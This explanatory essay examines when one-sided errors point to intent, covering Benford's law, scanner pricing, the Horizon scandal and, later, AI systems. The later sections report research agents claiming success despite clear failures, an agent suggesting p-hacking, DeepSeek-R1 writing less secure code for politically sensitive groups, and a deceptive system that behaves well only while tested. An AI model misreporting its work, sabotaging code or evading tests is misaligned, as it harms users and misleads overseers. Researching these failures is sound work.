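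Walker (2022), in *Compared to What?*, asked whether the score was any better than simpler methods, including a ranking of companies by sales growth and the F-Score, a standard measure of fraud risk that combines seven accounting variables. Walker had already made this comparison in a dissertation, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021). For every year from 1993 to 2012, Walker ranked American companies by each method, then counted how many of the company-years in the top tenth had led to an SEC enforcement case over accounting.

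The top tenth of the sample by F-Score contained 180 such cases, and the top tenth by sales growth contained 175. The top tenth by FSD score, which was not available for 1993, contained 90, compared with about 82 expected in a random tenth. Walker also estimated a new model from the F-Score's seven variables. Adding the FSD score to that model reduced the number of cases found from 162 to 158.

In the original paper's regression, companies whose accounts diverged more from Benford's law were less likely to face enforcement, the opposite of what a test for fraud should find. Walker calculated that moving from the 25th percentile of FSD scores to the 75th lowered the probability of enforcement from about 0.21% to 0.13%. According to Walker, Amiram and colleagues explained the negative relationship by suggesting that these companies had run out of room to manipulate their earnings.

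Enforcement cases are an imperfect test of a score meant to detect errors of all kinds, because the SEC pursues only a few errors. The F-Score also had an advantage, because its developers had fitted it to similar cases. But the ranking by sales growth needed no fitting and did almost as well as the F-Score.

The sample-size problem helps to explain the score's weakness. Amiram and colleagues concluded that most accounts conform to Benford's law, because 86% of the company-years in their sample passed a statistical test. But the average set of accounts had only 125 numbers, and Cano-Rodríguez calculates that more than a third of those numbers could have come from a different distribution without the accounts failing the test. The average MAD was also as high as it would be if someone had replaced about 35% of the numbers in a set that followed the law. It is much more plausible that honest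 accounts do not follow the law closely than that a third of the figures in ordinary accounts are wrong.

*Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) shows mathematically, and confirms with simulated figures, that a manipulation can raise the divergence score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that the effect doesn't depend on the manipulation's size. Groups of companies expected to have worse accounting did not have higher scores either.

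For example, suppose a company's accounts contain 125 numbers, of which too few begin with 1 and too many with 9. If the company inflates a profit of $9.8 million to $10.1 million, both digits move closer to their expected shares, and the FSD score falls by about 0.0018. In accounts with too many leading ones and too few leading nines, the same inflation would raise the score by the same amount. Inflating a profit from $1.1 million to $1.9 million would not change the score, although it is a much larger manipulation in percentage terms.

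Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen do not appear to have published a reply to either criticism. Other researchers still defend the general approach. In *Catch me if you can*, Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025) developed a different Benford-based measure, the AB-score, and report that combining it with the F-Score predicted fraud most accurately. This does not fit well with Walker's finding that the FSD score added nothing to the F-Score's variables, although the AB-score may capture something that the FSD score misses. Even if it does, better predictions across thousands of companies would not show which figures in a company's accounts are wrong, or in which direction.

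### Language models prefer low digits

Language models are AI systems that learn to write from enormous collections of text, and the numbers in that text also tend to follow Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) confirmed this for a 22.4-terabyte collection that developers use for training. The researchers then gave six openly available models seven kinds of mathematical problem, such as multiplication and simple equations. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers.

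Shao and colleagues found that the models wrote low digits too often. Mistral-7B's mistakes favored low digits even more than its answers as a whole did. The first wrong digits in its incorrect answers occurred in proportions close to Benford's law. In another test, they asked a Llama model to double the last number in a list ending in 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. The model wrote that the last number was 1.81, but it chose correctly when a similar list ended in 1.05.

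Shao and colleagues traced the preference mainly to neurons, the small computing units in a model, in its later layers. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, the models wrote fewer ones. On one task, the share of ones in Mistral-7B's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Depending on the model and task, the change corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. It also made some correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose or fell by less than 1.5 percentage points.

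The experiment is good evidence that these neurons cause some of the mistakes. It does not prove that the training text caused the preference, and Shao and colleagues do not claim that it did. Testing that would require training models on text with different digit frequencies. They also tested only fairly small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

The preference is a bias that serves no goal, as an ordinary software defect can be. Suppose a company uses such a model to read its suppliers' invoices, and the model records $8,260 as $1,810. The company gains because it underpays the supplier. If it uses the same model to prepare its own sales invoices, the same mistake costs it money. Who benefits depends on where the company uses the model. An investigator who saw only the suppliers' invoices could easily suspect that somebody had designed the system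 to underpay.

A preference for low digits can also produce numbers that are too high. One of the models solved an equation whose answer was 16 and wrote 161, and the extra 1 made the answer about ten times too large. Counting digits could therefore mislead an investigator who wants to find out whether a model's mistakes favour anyone. The investigator would have to compare the amounts with the correct ones.

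Digit tests are hard to interpret on machine-generated numbers. Nigrini already advises against using them on automated entries, because a few types of transaction may dominate. A courier company that charges $25.35 for its most popular delivery will have far more amounts starting with 25 than Benford's law predicts. The tests might also miss numbers invented by a language model. Linville's students used too many high digits, which exposed them, but a model that has learned Benford's law from its training text might invent invoices with more natural-looking digits, though none of these studies tested this.

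The models' genuine mistakes raise a similar difficulty. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the correct answers did not follow Benford's law, and the mistakes made the digits fit it more closely. An auditor who treated a close fit as a sign of reliable data would have trusted the answers more because of the mistakes.

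## When do ordinary software defects favour one party?

The earlier comparison of explanations for a one-sided pattern was based on the assumption that an innocent process might favour the company 80% of the time. Software defects can favour the company that often, or much more often, without anyone intending it.

### One fault, many identical mistakes

Software defects are seldom statistically random, because a program normally does the same thing each time it receives the same input. One fault repeats its mistake in the same direction, like the outdated price list in the earlier example. Chance plays a part mostly when a programmer introduces the fault.

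Suppose three faults cause 70%, 20% and 10% of a billing program's mistakes. All the mistakes from a given fault favour the same party, which is equally likely to be the company or its customers. At least 70% of all the mistakes must then favour one party. Half the time, the two largest faults will favour the same party, and the figure will be at least 90%.

Some faults can go only one way. A program that occasionally records a delivery twice will overstate the stock, and never understate it.

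### Defaults and rounding

A default is what a program does without other instructions. *Price Check* (1996), a survey of checkout scanners by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission and other agencies, describes a sale in which customers get a second item at half price, but the cashier has to type in the reduced price. A cashier who doesn't know about the sale, or forgets it, charges full price for both items, so every such mistake overcharges the customer. Cashiers are much less likely to make the opposite mistake, because few people type in a discount by accident.

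Rounding rules can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a program calculates bills to a tenth of a cent, and all ten final digits are equally common, rounding every bill up to a whole cent adds 0.45 cents on average. Over ten million bills, the company gains $45,000.

Even the rounding rule taught in schools slightly favours the biller. Rounding down the digits 1 to 4 cancels out rounding up 6 to 9, but a final 5 always goes up, which adds an average of 0.05 cents per bill, or $5,000 over ten million bills. Programmers can remove this bias by rounding fives to the nearest even cent, but one who uses the school rule may never have thought about who gains from it.

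### Which mistakes get repaired

Suppose 1,000 mistakes arise in a company's software, half of which hurt the company and half of which help it. Staff find and fix 80% of the mistakes that hurt the company, because they investigate when money is missing, but only 20% of those that help it.

| | Hurt the owner | Help the owner | Share that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that arise | 500 | 500 | 50% |
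| Fixed in the first round | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Left after the first round | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Left after a second, similar round | 20 | 320 | 94% |

Writing *r*<sub>1</sub> for the share of harmful mistakes that staff fix and *r*<sub>2</sub> for the share of helpful ones, the share of survivors that help the owner is

(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) / ((1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)),

which here is 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 80%. The programmers wrote faults that leaned neither way, and the repairs did the rest. The lean also grows with age, so old software that the staff have maintained carefully may look more suspicious than new software.

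Anyone who studied the company's repair log instead of the running program would see the opposite pattern. In the log, 80% of the mistakes hurt the company, so the software seems biased against it.

All of this can happen without bad faith, but bad faith is still possible. A manager who learns of a favourable mistake and decides to leave it is close to the selective correction that auditors treat as a form of bias, yet the counts in the table would be the same whether or not the manager knew.

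Which party the mistakes favour also depends on who notices them. In a shop, customers complain about overcharges but have less reason to report undercharges, so the mistakes that remain should tend to favour the customer. The FTC's advice to retailers, *Good Pricing Practices*, recommends checking prices in every section of a store several times a year, as the only way to find all the undercharges. A Pennsylvania trade association estimated that undercharges outnumber overcharges by 70 to 30, and that the average supermarket loses about $31,000 a year from scanning errors as a result.

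### What the scanner surveys found

In the 1996 survey, inspectors from seven states checked 17,298 items in 294 stores. The FTC's *Price Check II* (1998) covered 107,096 items in 1,033 stores, and this time inspectors checked sale and regularly priced items separately where they could.

| | Overcharges | Undercharges | Share that favour the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, all items | 388 | 446 | 47% |
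| 1998, all items | 1,825 | 1,769 | 51% |
| 1998, sale items | 1,008 | 566 | 64% |
| 1998, regularly priced items | 691 | 1,100 | 39% |

The 1998 total, which includes 229 errors from mixed inspections, is about as evenly split as chance would produce. But it combines two large imbalances in opposite directions, each roughly ten standard deviations from an even split if the errors were independent. They were not fully independent, since one out-of-date price file can cause many errors in a store, but this clustering seems unlikely to explain the imbalances entirely.

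Errors on sale items tend to favour the store for a fairly simple reason. When a sale starts, staff have to change the price in the computer, on the shelf and on any signs within a short time. If they put up the sign but forget to update the computer, the customer pays the old, higher price. Wrong computer prices accounted for 323 of the overcharges on sale items and 103 of the undercharges.

The inspectors' definition of an error probably added to this lean toward overcharges, because they compared the till price with the lowest price the store had posted or advertised. If an item is $4 in a flyer and $5 on the shelf tag, a till that charges $5 counts as overcharging, even though it matches the tag. Prices for sale items can appear in more places, so there are more chances for one of them to be lower than the till price.

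It is less clear why errors on regularly priced items tended to favour the customer. Stores may have corrected some overcharges after complaints, or sale prices may have stayed in the computer after the signs came down, but the survey did not test either explanation.

Even the overall direction of the errors depends on whether they are counted or added up in dollars. In 1998 overcharges were slightly more common than undercharges, but they averaged $3.20 and undercharges averaged $5.28. Stores therefore gained about $5,800 from overcharges on the items checked and lost about $9,300 from undercharges.

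The direction of the errors also varied by type of store. In drug stores, 310 errors were overcharges and 134 were undercharges, so 70% favoured the store, while in department stores undercharges outnumbered overcharges. The 1996 report attributed many scanner errors to inattention or carelessness rather than wilfulness. That seems right for most of them, but the surveys were not designed to detect intent. In 1998 the inspectors asked store employees what had caused each error, and an employee who knew of a deliberate overcharge would have had little reason to mention it.

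The states did not use a statistical procedure to choose the stores, so the FTC cautions against projecting the 1998 results nationwide. *Pricing accuracy at grocery stores and other retail stores using scanners* (1998), a separate study of 146,518 items in nine states, also found more undercharges than overcharges.

### Choosing the option that looks best

A program can produce one-sided mistakes even if each of its estimates is as likely to be too high as too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens when a decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its value was overestimated, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average.

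In their simplest case, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The option that looks best is then overestimated by about 0.85σ on average. This is because the distance between the highest and lowest of three numbers is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs. The average gap between two such estimates is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so the average distance between the highest and lowest is 3σ/√π, or about 1.69σ. By symmetry, the highest estimate is on average as far above the true value as the lowest is below it, so it exceeds the true value by half that distance, or about 0.85σ.

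The chosen option's estimate is too high unless all three estimates are too low, which happens one time in eight. So in 20 such decisions, the chosen option would be overestimated 17.5 times on average. That is as lopsided as the 17 mistakes out of 20 that made an auditor suspicious in the earlier example.

The same arithmetic applies to costs, with the signs reversed. Suppose a purchasing program predicts what three builders will cost and hires the one with the lowest prediction. All three would actually cost €100,000, and the predictions vary around that figure with a standard deviation of €10,000. The winning prediction averages about €91,500, so the average job overruns by about €8,500. An auditor who saw overruns on seven jobs out of eight might suspect that the builders were colluding with whoever set up the program. The predictions for the losing builders would be too high on average,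 which would offset the overruns, but nobody finds out what those builders would have charged.

With ten equally good options instead of three, the overestimate rises to about 1.54σ. It is smaller if the options' true values differ. When those values vary as much as the errors do, picking the best of three gives an average overestimate of about 0.6σ.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to trust each estimate less. If the true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and standard deviation τ, a better estimate than the raw figure *v* is

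*m* + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) (*v* − *m*).

When τ and σ are equal, the program should keep only half of any difference from the average. This correction removes the bias if *m*, τ and σ are right, but in practice someone has to estimate them too.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office spent years treating accounting shortfalls as evidence of theft, even though its own software could produce them. From about 2000, the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of its branches had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. In many cases it also prosecuted for theft or false accounting.

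More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In the High Court judgment *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)* of December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in the Horizon software could create shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He also found that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch data from outside the branch without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

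One of the Horizon bugs could only make a branch look short, because it duplicated incoming cash. At Dalmellington in Scotland, Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash transfer four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 arriving, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Other faults could create surpluses, but subpostmasters were not prosecuted for those. The cases that reached the courts would therefore have been nearly all shortfalls even if Horizon had produced surpluses just as often. The Post Office may also have had little reason to look hard for the faults, because it avoided the loss when a subpostmaster covered an apparent shortfall.

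A duplicated entry can produce the same shortfall as theft, so the Post Office could treat a shortfall as theft only by assuming that a software fault was almost certainly not the cause. According to the first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published by Sir Wyn Williams in July 2025, some employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data was always accurate. About 1,000 people were convicted using Horizon evidence, and Williams reported that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the scandal. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute.

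Horizon had no aim in producing the shortfalls, but that does not excuse the choices its defenders made about what to disclose and whom to prosecute.

### Rules that do not ask about motive

Inspectors of fuel pumps and shop scales routinely deal with one-sided errors and seldom know what caused them. American states base their rules on Handbook 44, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The current edition (NIST, 2026) requires businesses to keep their measuring equipment in proper operating condition. Equipment at a single place of business fails this requirement if its errors are "predominantly" in the business's favour. The rule applies to the equipment as a whole and to each type separately, and it does not mention motive.

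The handbook does not define "predominantly" in that rule, but Illinois does. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Maintenance of Equipment* (2008), a business fails if most of its devices err in its favour and their average error favours it by more than half the maintenance tolerance, the error allowed for equipment in use. It also fails if the average error for any single product or grade exceeds that limit.

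In a hypothetical petrol station with ten pumps and a tolerance of 6 cubic inches on a five-gallon test, eight pumps deliver 4.5 cubic inches too little and two deliver 1 cubic inch too much. Every pump is within the tolerance, but the average shortfall is 3.4 cubic inches, so the station fails. If the eight pumps were each short by only 2 cubic inches, the average shortfall would be 1.4 and the station would pass this part of the test, although the same pumps would still favour it. Illinois therefore takes into account both the direction and the size of the errors, much as auditors do when they compare a one-sided error with a materiality threshold.

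Handbook 44 also requires anyone who adjusts a device to bring its error as close to zero as practicable. Without that rule, an owner could set every pump to err in the owner's favour by almost the full tolerance.

The FTC reported in 1996 that Philadelphia had a similar rule for food stores. A store with at least three overcharges for every undercharge in three consecutive inspections had to put a price on every item until it passed four inspections in a row. A store equally likely to overcharge or undercharge would rarely meet this threshold. With eight errors per inspection, such a store would have about a 14% chance of six or more overcharges in one inspection and a 0.3% chance in all three. A store that left the same wrong prices in its computer would meet the threshold much more often, which is reasonable because the remedy was better price labelling rather than a finding of fraud.

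Rules like these work because inspectors can measure the true quantity or look up the posted price, and the owner can fix the fault fairly cheaply. Inspectors can order a recalibration without knowing whether the owner is dishonest.

### What the court decided in *Swoben*

American courts faced a harder case when an insurer's method of looking for mistakes was itself one-sided. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each older or disabled person they cover, and pays more for sicker people. Insurers report diagnosis codes to show how sick their members are. An insurer is underpaid when a code is missing and overpaid when the medical records do not support a code. Insurers must certify that their data are accurate, complete and truthful to the best of their knowledge, information and belief.

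James Swoben, a whistleblower, sued several insurers and a physician group under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. He alleged that from 2005 the companies had reviewed old medical records in a way designed to find missing codes but not unsupported ones. The reviewers could not see which codes the insurers had already submitted, and a template for reporting results had space to add codes but not to withdraw them. He also alleged that government audits had found more than 20% of the insurers' codes unsupported, and that this should have warned the companies.

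If the allegations were true, the companies had deliberately built a repair process that fixed only the mistakes that hurt them.

A district court dismissed *Swoben v. United Healthcare* and refused to let Swoben amend his complaint. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that refusal (Fisher, 2016). They held that an insurer cannot honestly certify its data if it deliberately designs its reviews to avoid finding unsupported codes that it might have found with reasonable diligence. The law therefore recognises Swoben's theory, and he could file a new complaint.

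The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, because at that stage judges assume the facts in a complaint and ask whether they would amount to a violation. Fisher also wrote that one-sided reviews can make a certification false but do not always do so. Hiding earlier codes from the reviewers may even be good practice, because reviewers who know the codes might look for support for them. It becomes a problem when the insurer uses it to avoid finding codes that it should withdraw, or to conceal them.

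In its amended opinion of December 2016, the court found the allegations detailed enough against United Healthcare and the physician group, HealthCare Partners, but not against Aetna, WellPoint and Health Net (Justia, *United States v. United Healthcare Insurance Co*, 2016). Swoben could try to add the missing detail.

Unlike Handbook 44, the False Claims Act considers what the defendant knew. But it does not require proof of a specific intent to defraud, because deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth is enough. A plaintiff can therefore rely on how a review was designed, which documents and software may show.

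Swoben's allegations against United never went to trial. The government took up the case, but the district judge dismissed its complaint on 5 October 2017 with permission to amend, according to the law firm AGG's *Early Victory*. A week later the government withdrew the complaint, keeping the right to sue again.

A related case against UnitedHealth, *Poehling*, has got further but has had problems with evidence. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments* reports the government's claim that Medicare would have paid $2.1 billion less if the company had deleted unsupported codes. In March 2025 a special master, a lawyer appointed to advise the judge, recommended ruling for the company. Mintz's *Medicare Advantage Under the Microscope* (2026), a law firm's review, explains that the government had not compared any of the codes with the medical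 records, but had assumed a code was unsupported if the company's own reviewers had not also found it. The judge had not yet ruled when Mintz published its review in January 2026.

The government could show which mistakes the company's reviews were designed to find, but the special master thought it had not shown that any code was wrong.

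## Do the mistakes of AI systems lean in a consistent direction?

An auditor usually sees each mistake only once, but researchers studying an AI model can give it the same task thirty times and check whether it makes the same mistake each time. A model that repeats its mistakes exactly doesn't necessarily favour anyone, though this consistency is easily confused with a one-sided pattern because people call both bias. A model can also favour one party through mistakes that change from run to run.

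### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error on each task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far the answers spread around that average. Suppose the correct amount on an invoice is €100, and a model answers 104, 108, 104 and 108 in four runs. The average is 106, so the squared bias is 36. Each answer is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The average squared error is the sum of the two, 40.

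Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, which in this example is 4/40, or 10%. For a set of tasks, the formula is

error-incoherence = Σ variance<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ error<sub>*i*</sub>.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors in every run, while a score of 1 means its average answer is right and all its errors come from variation between runs. The score depends on the kind of errors the model makes, not how many, so a model that is rarely wrong can still score close to 1.

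The tasks included GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In summer 2025 the team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 runs per question. For GPQA and MMLU, the team ran each question three times with each of ten sets of example questions. The answers to such questions are not amounts, so the team mainly measured error using the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers, and split that error in a similar way.

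The arithmetic is simplest for SWE-bench, where a model's code either passes a test or fails it. If the code passes a test in a share *p* of the runs, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These sum to 1 − *p*, so the error-incoherence for that test is *p*. A test that the code fails every time counts as pure bias, whether the model had a wrong goal or just couldn't solve the problem.

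### Longer reasoning and larger models

Most clearly, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared different runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. Long reasoning may still be a symptom rather than a cause, since a model whose reasoning has gone wrong probably also takes longer to finish.

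The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how difficult the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although the trend was noisy.

The team also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and each had to follow its own predictions from 4,096 starting points. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This is limited evidence about misaligned objectives because all the training examples had the right target.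 The variance also came from the range of starting points, not from repeated runs of the same task.

### Averaging, and where bias comes from

Averaging several answers to the same question reduces variance but not bias. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. For groups of *E* answers, the variance fell to 1/*E* of its original size, as theory predicts for independent answers, while the bias stayed the same.

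Hägele and colleagues divide the bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias<sub>mesa</sub> + bias<sub>spec</sub>

The first part is how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective, the goal that training rewards. The second is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The payment system from the beginning approves inflated invoices because paying them keeps complaints low. If its developers had rewarded it for avoiding complaints, it could follow its training objective perfectly and still overpay, and all of its bias would come from the reward.

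The two parts can also cancel. If the reward favours paying €5 too much, and the model on average pays €5 less than the reward favours, the measured bias is zero. Correcting the model to follow its reward more closely would then make the payments worse.

The team believes that the training objectives for its tasks closely matched the intended ones. It worries that in other settings bias<sub>spec</sub> could become the main source of error as more capable models reduce the other kinds. The results therefore provide little reassurance about systems whose developers reward the wrong thing.

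### The critics and the replies

Critics objected that bias from inability is different from bias from propensity, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way when the system could do otherwise. A small model may give the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time because it doesn't know the right one. By this measure, a broken program that always gives the same output makes coherent errors. A member of the team agreed about the broken program, but replied that a deceptive system would still show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome that nobody intended. A consistently pursued wrong goal should indeed produce bias, but bias can have many other causes, and the tests would not detect it in a system that behaved well only while being tested.

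The critics also argued that a small consistent part can be dangerous even when variance makes up nearly all of the error. For example, the earlier defect adds 50 cents to every invoice, among random mistakes with a standard deviation of €10. The error-incoherence is 99.75%, yet over 10,000 invoices the defect still costs €5,000. The team replied that high variance is still better, because any unintended goal would then probably differ between runs and over time. This reply is more convincing for a single long project than for a decision that a system repeats thousands of times.

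Another objection was that variation can be deliberate. Good poker players have to vary their play, or opponents will learn to predict it, and a measure based on consistency could wrongly count this variation as confusion.

Hägele and colleagues revised both the paper and its accompanying blog post. They replaced the general term "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" to clarify that they had measured only how consistent the errors were between runs. In the revised post, they describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as "inconsistent". They call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for, and add that badly chosen training goals remain a problem. In the paper's abstract, they still suggest that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is the less likely kind of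 failure. The experiments support this only weakly, since they tested models from 2025 on tasks with known answers.

### Why bias in this sense is not a lean

Suppose two models each decide 100 disputed invoices ten times. Model A gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs of each case, but its answers favour the payer in half the cases and the payee in the other half. Model B is right in six of the ten runs in every case, and 90% of its wrong answers favour the payer.

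| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 400 |
| In the payer's favour | 500 | 360 |
| In the payee's favour | 500 | 40 |
| Bias in each case (0/1 method) | 1 | 0 |
| Variance in each case (0/1 method) | 0 | 0.4 |

The last two rows use the 0/1 decomposition, which counts each answer as right or wrong. The bias is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The variance is the share of runs that differ from the most common answer. Hägele and colleagues do not calculate error-incoherence with this method, because the two parts don't simply add up when a model's most common answer is right in some cases and wrong in others. Neither model here has such a mixture, so model A's error is all bias and model B's is all variance, yet only model B leans towards one party.

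The difference comes from squaring. If *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is a model's average mistake in case *i*, positive when it favours the payer, error-incoherence depends on the sum of the *b*<sub>*i*</sub>², and squaring removes the signs. An auditor looking for a one-sided pattern adds up the *b*<sub>*i*</sub> themselves. If each of model A's wrong answers is off by €10, every *b*<sub>*i*</sub> is +10 or −10. The squares add up to 10,000 even though the mistakes add up to zero.

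The 0/1 method gives the largest possible contrast between the two models. If model B's wrong answers are also off by €10, its average error favours the payer by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 10 = €3.20. The squared bias is then 10.24 and the variance 29.76, so model B's error-incoherence is 74% instead of 100%, while model A's is still zero.

Repeated runs can make model B's lean easier to see. If someone averages 32 independent answers to each case, the variance falls to 0.93, and over 90% of the remaining error comes from the lean. If the company instead takes the majority answer from many runs, model B will nearly always be right, and the lean will almost disappear. Neither method would remove model A's mistakes.

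Most of the questions in the 2026 study could not have revealed a lean, because nobody gains from a wrong answer about physics. The safety questions come closest to revealing one. When a question has one safe and one unsafe answer, all the mistakes must go in the same direction. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every run of one question about being disconnected. To find a lean in the auditor's sense, researchers need tasks in which a mistake helps an identifiable party or supports a particular result.

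### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

In one such study, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of the customer, which had no bearing on the work. It ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, collecting 30,250 responses. Another language model graded the code for security, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in the 85 responses that a person checked.

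The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% without any sensitive description to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. Each description had 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250 responses, the gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, and one or two gaps that large in this direction could arise by chance among 120 comparisons. The consistent direction across related topics is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, all topics on which the Chinese government is sensitive.

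In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the model to build a website for a Uyghur community. Every attempt had severe flaws, and the first version left its administration page open to anyone. The flaws in a comparable site for football fans were much less serious.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why DeepSeek's model produces these flaws, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It finds it more plausible that political training taught the model to associate these names with something negative, and that this association also affected its code. If so, neither the developers nor the model intended the flaws, although an investigator who asked who benefits from them would probably think of the Chinese government. Under this explanation, the model would write worse code for any group that its training presents in a bad light,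 whether or not the Chinese government would benefit.

### Models that prefer text written by models

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias that benefits anyone who uses a language model to write their sales pitch. The researchers took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a description written by a person. Five language models wrote their own descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and machine-written versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

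| Texts written by GPT-4 | Chosen by language models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

Both descriptions were of the same item, so neither choice was a mistake in itself. The evidence of a lean is the gap between the models' choices and the people's. Laurito and colleagues had only 13 human judges, six for each type of item, so the human percentages are rough. But the gap for products was 53 percentage points, which is too wide for that to matter much.

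Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models were recognising AI authorship, since the prompts never said who had written each description. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to test a related possibility, that models try to promote their own work. If they did, each model should choose its own descriptions more often than other models choose them. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked machine-written text, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

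The reanalysis would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point extra preference by a model for its own text, so any such preference was much weaker than the one the models shared. Familiarity seems to explain the shared preference better than self-promotion does. Żatuchin cites earlier work in which models gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, whoever had written it. Such a preference would come from training and serve no goal. The data cannot exclude a goal of favouring AI systems as a group, but the results don't require one.

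### Do research agents favour the hoped-for result?

AI agents now carry out whole research projects, and some lean towards the result the researcher hopes for. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, reports that the agents consistently claimed success despite clear failures. The paper suggests that the training reward may be the cause, because people rate a model's answers during training and tend to give agreeable ones higher ratings. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after that stage of training.

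Sometimes the direction of the mistakes comes from the user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps employees compare two versions of a product. In some sessions it recommended p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. For example, it suggested leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some employees had practically asked for this, and one wanted valid reasons for removing a date that kept the result from being significant. The mistakes favour the new version, but the aim behind them is the employee's, as in the earlier case of someone who rigs a payment program.

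Other mistakes go against the hoped-for result. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, warns that agents often take a crash as proof that a method does not work. One agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method could not handle larger problems. An unnecessary table of numbers had filled the memory, and once the agent removed it, the method clearly beat the standard one. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that announced it had refuted a hypothesis and then defended this conclusion against its own evidence. An earlier version of its experiment had reached 100% accuracy, before the agent made its artificial data much harder. These cases suggest that some agents lean towards whatever conclusion they have already reached, or towards finishing the job, and not always towards the hoped-for result.

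In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents personas with opposite views on immigration and had them use the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents with an anti-immigration persona tended to find that it does, and those with a pro-immigration persona tended to find the opposite. The gap between their results was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views.

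Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then picked one to report. The two groups got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results diverged as the agents chose what to try next, and the final choice widened the gap. The agents reached opposing conclusions even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

Few of the reports contained an obvious mistake. Across the four questions, 137 of 160 reports passed a methodological review by another AI system, and most human experts approved 31 of the 40 they checked. Like the four low provisions in the earlier audit example, each analysis was defensible on its own, and the lean appeared only when someone compared them. The cause is known here because Miao and colleagues put the opinions into the agents' instructions.

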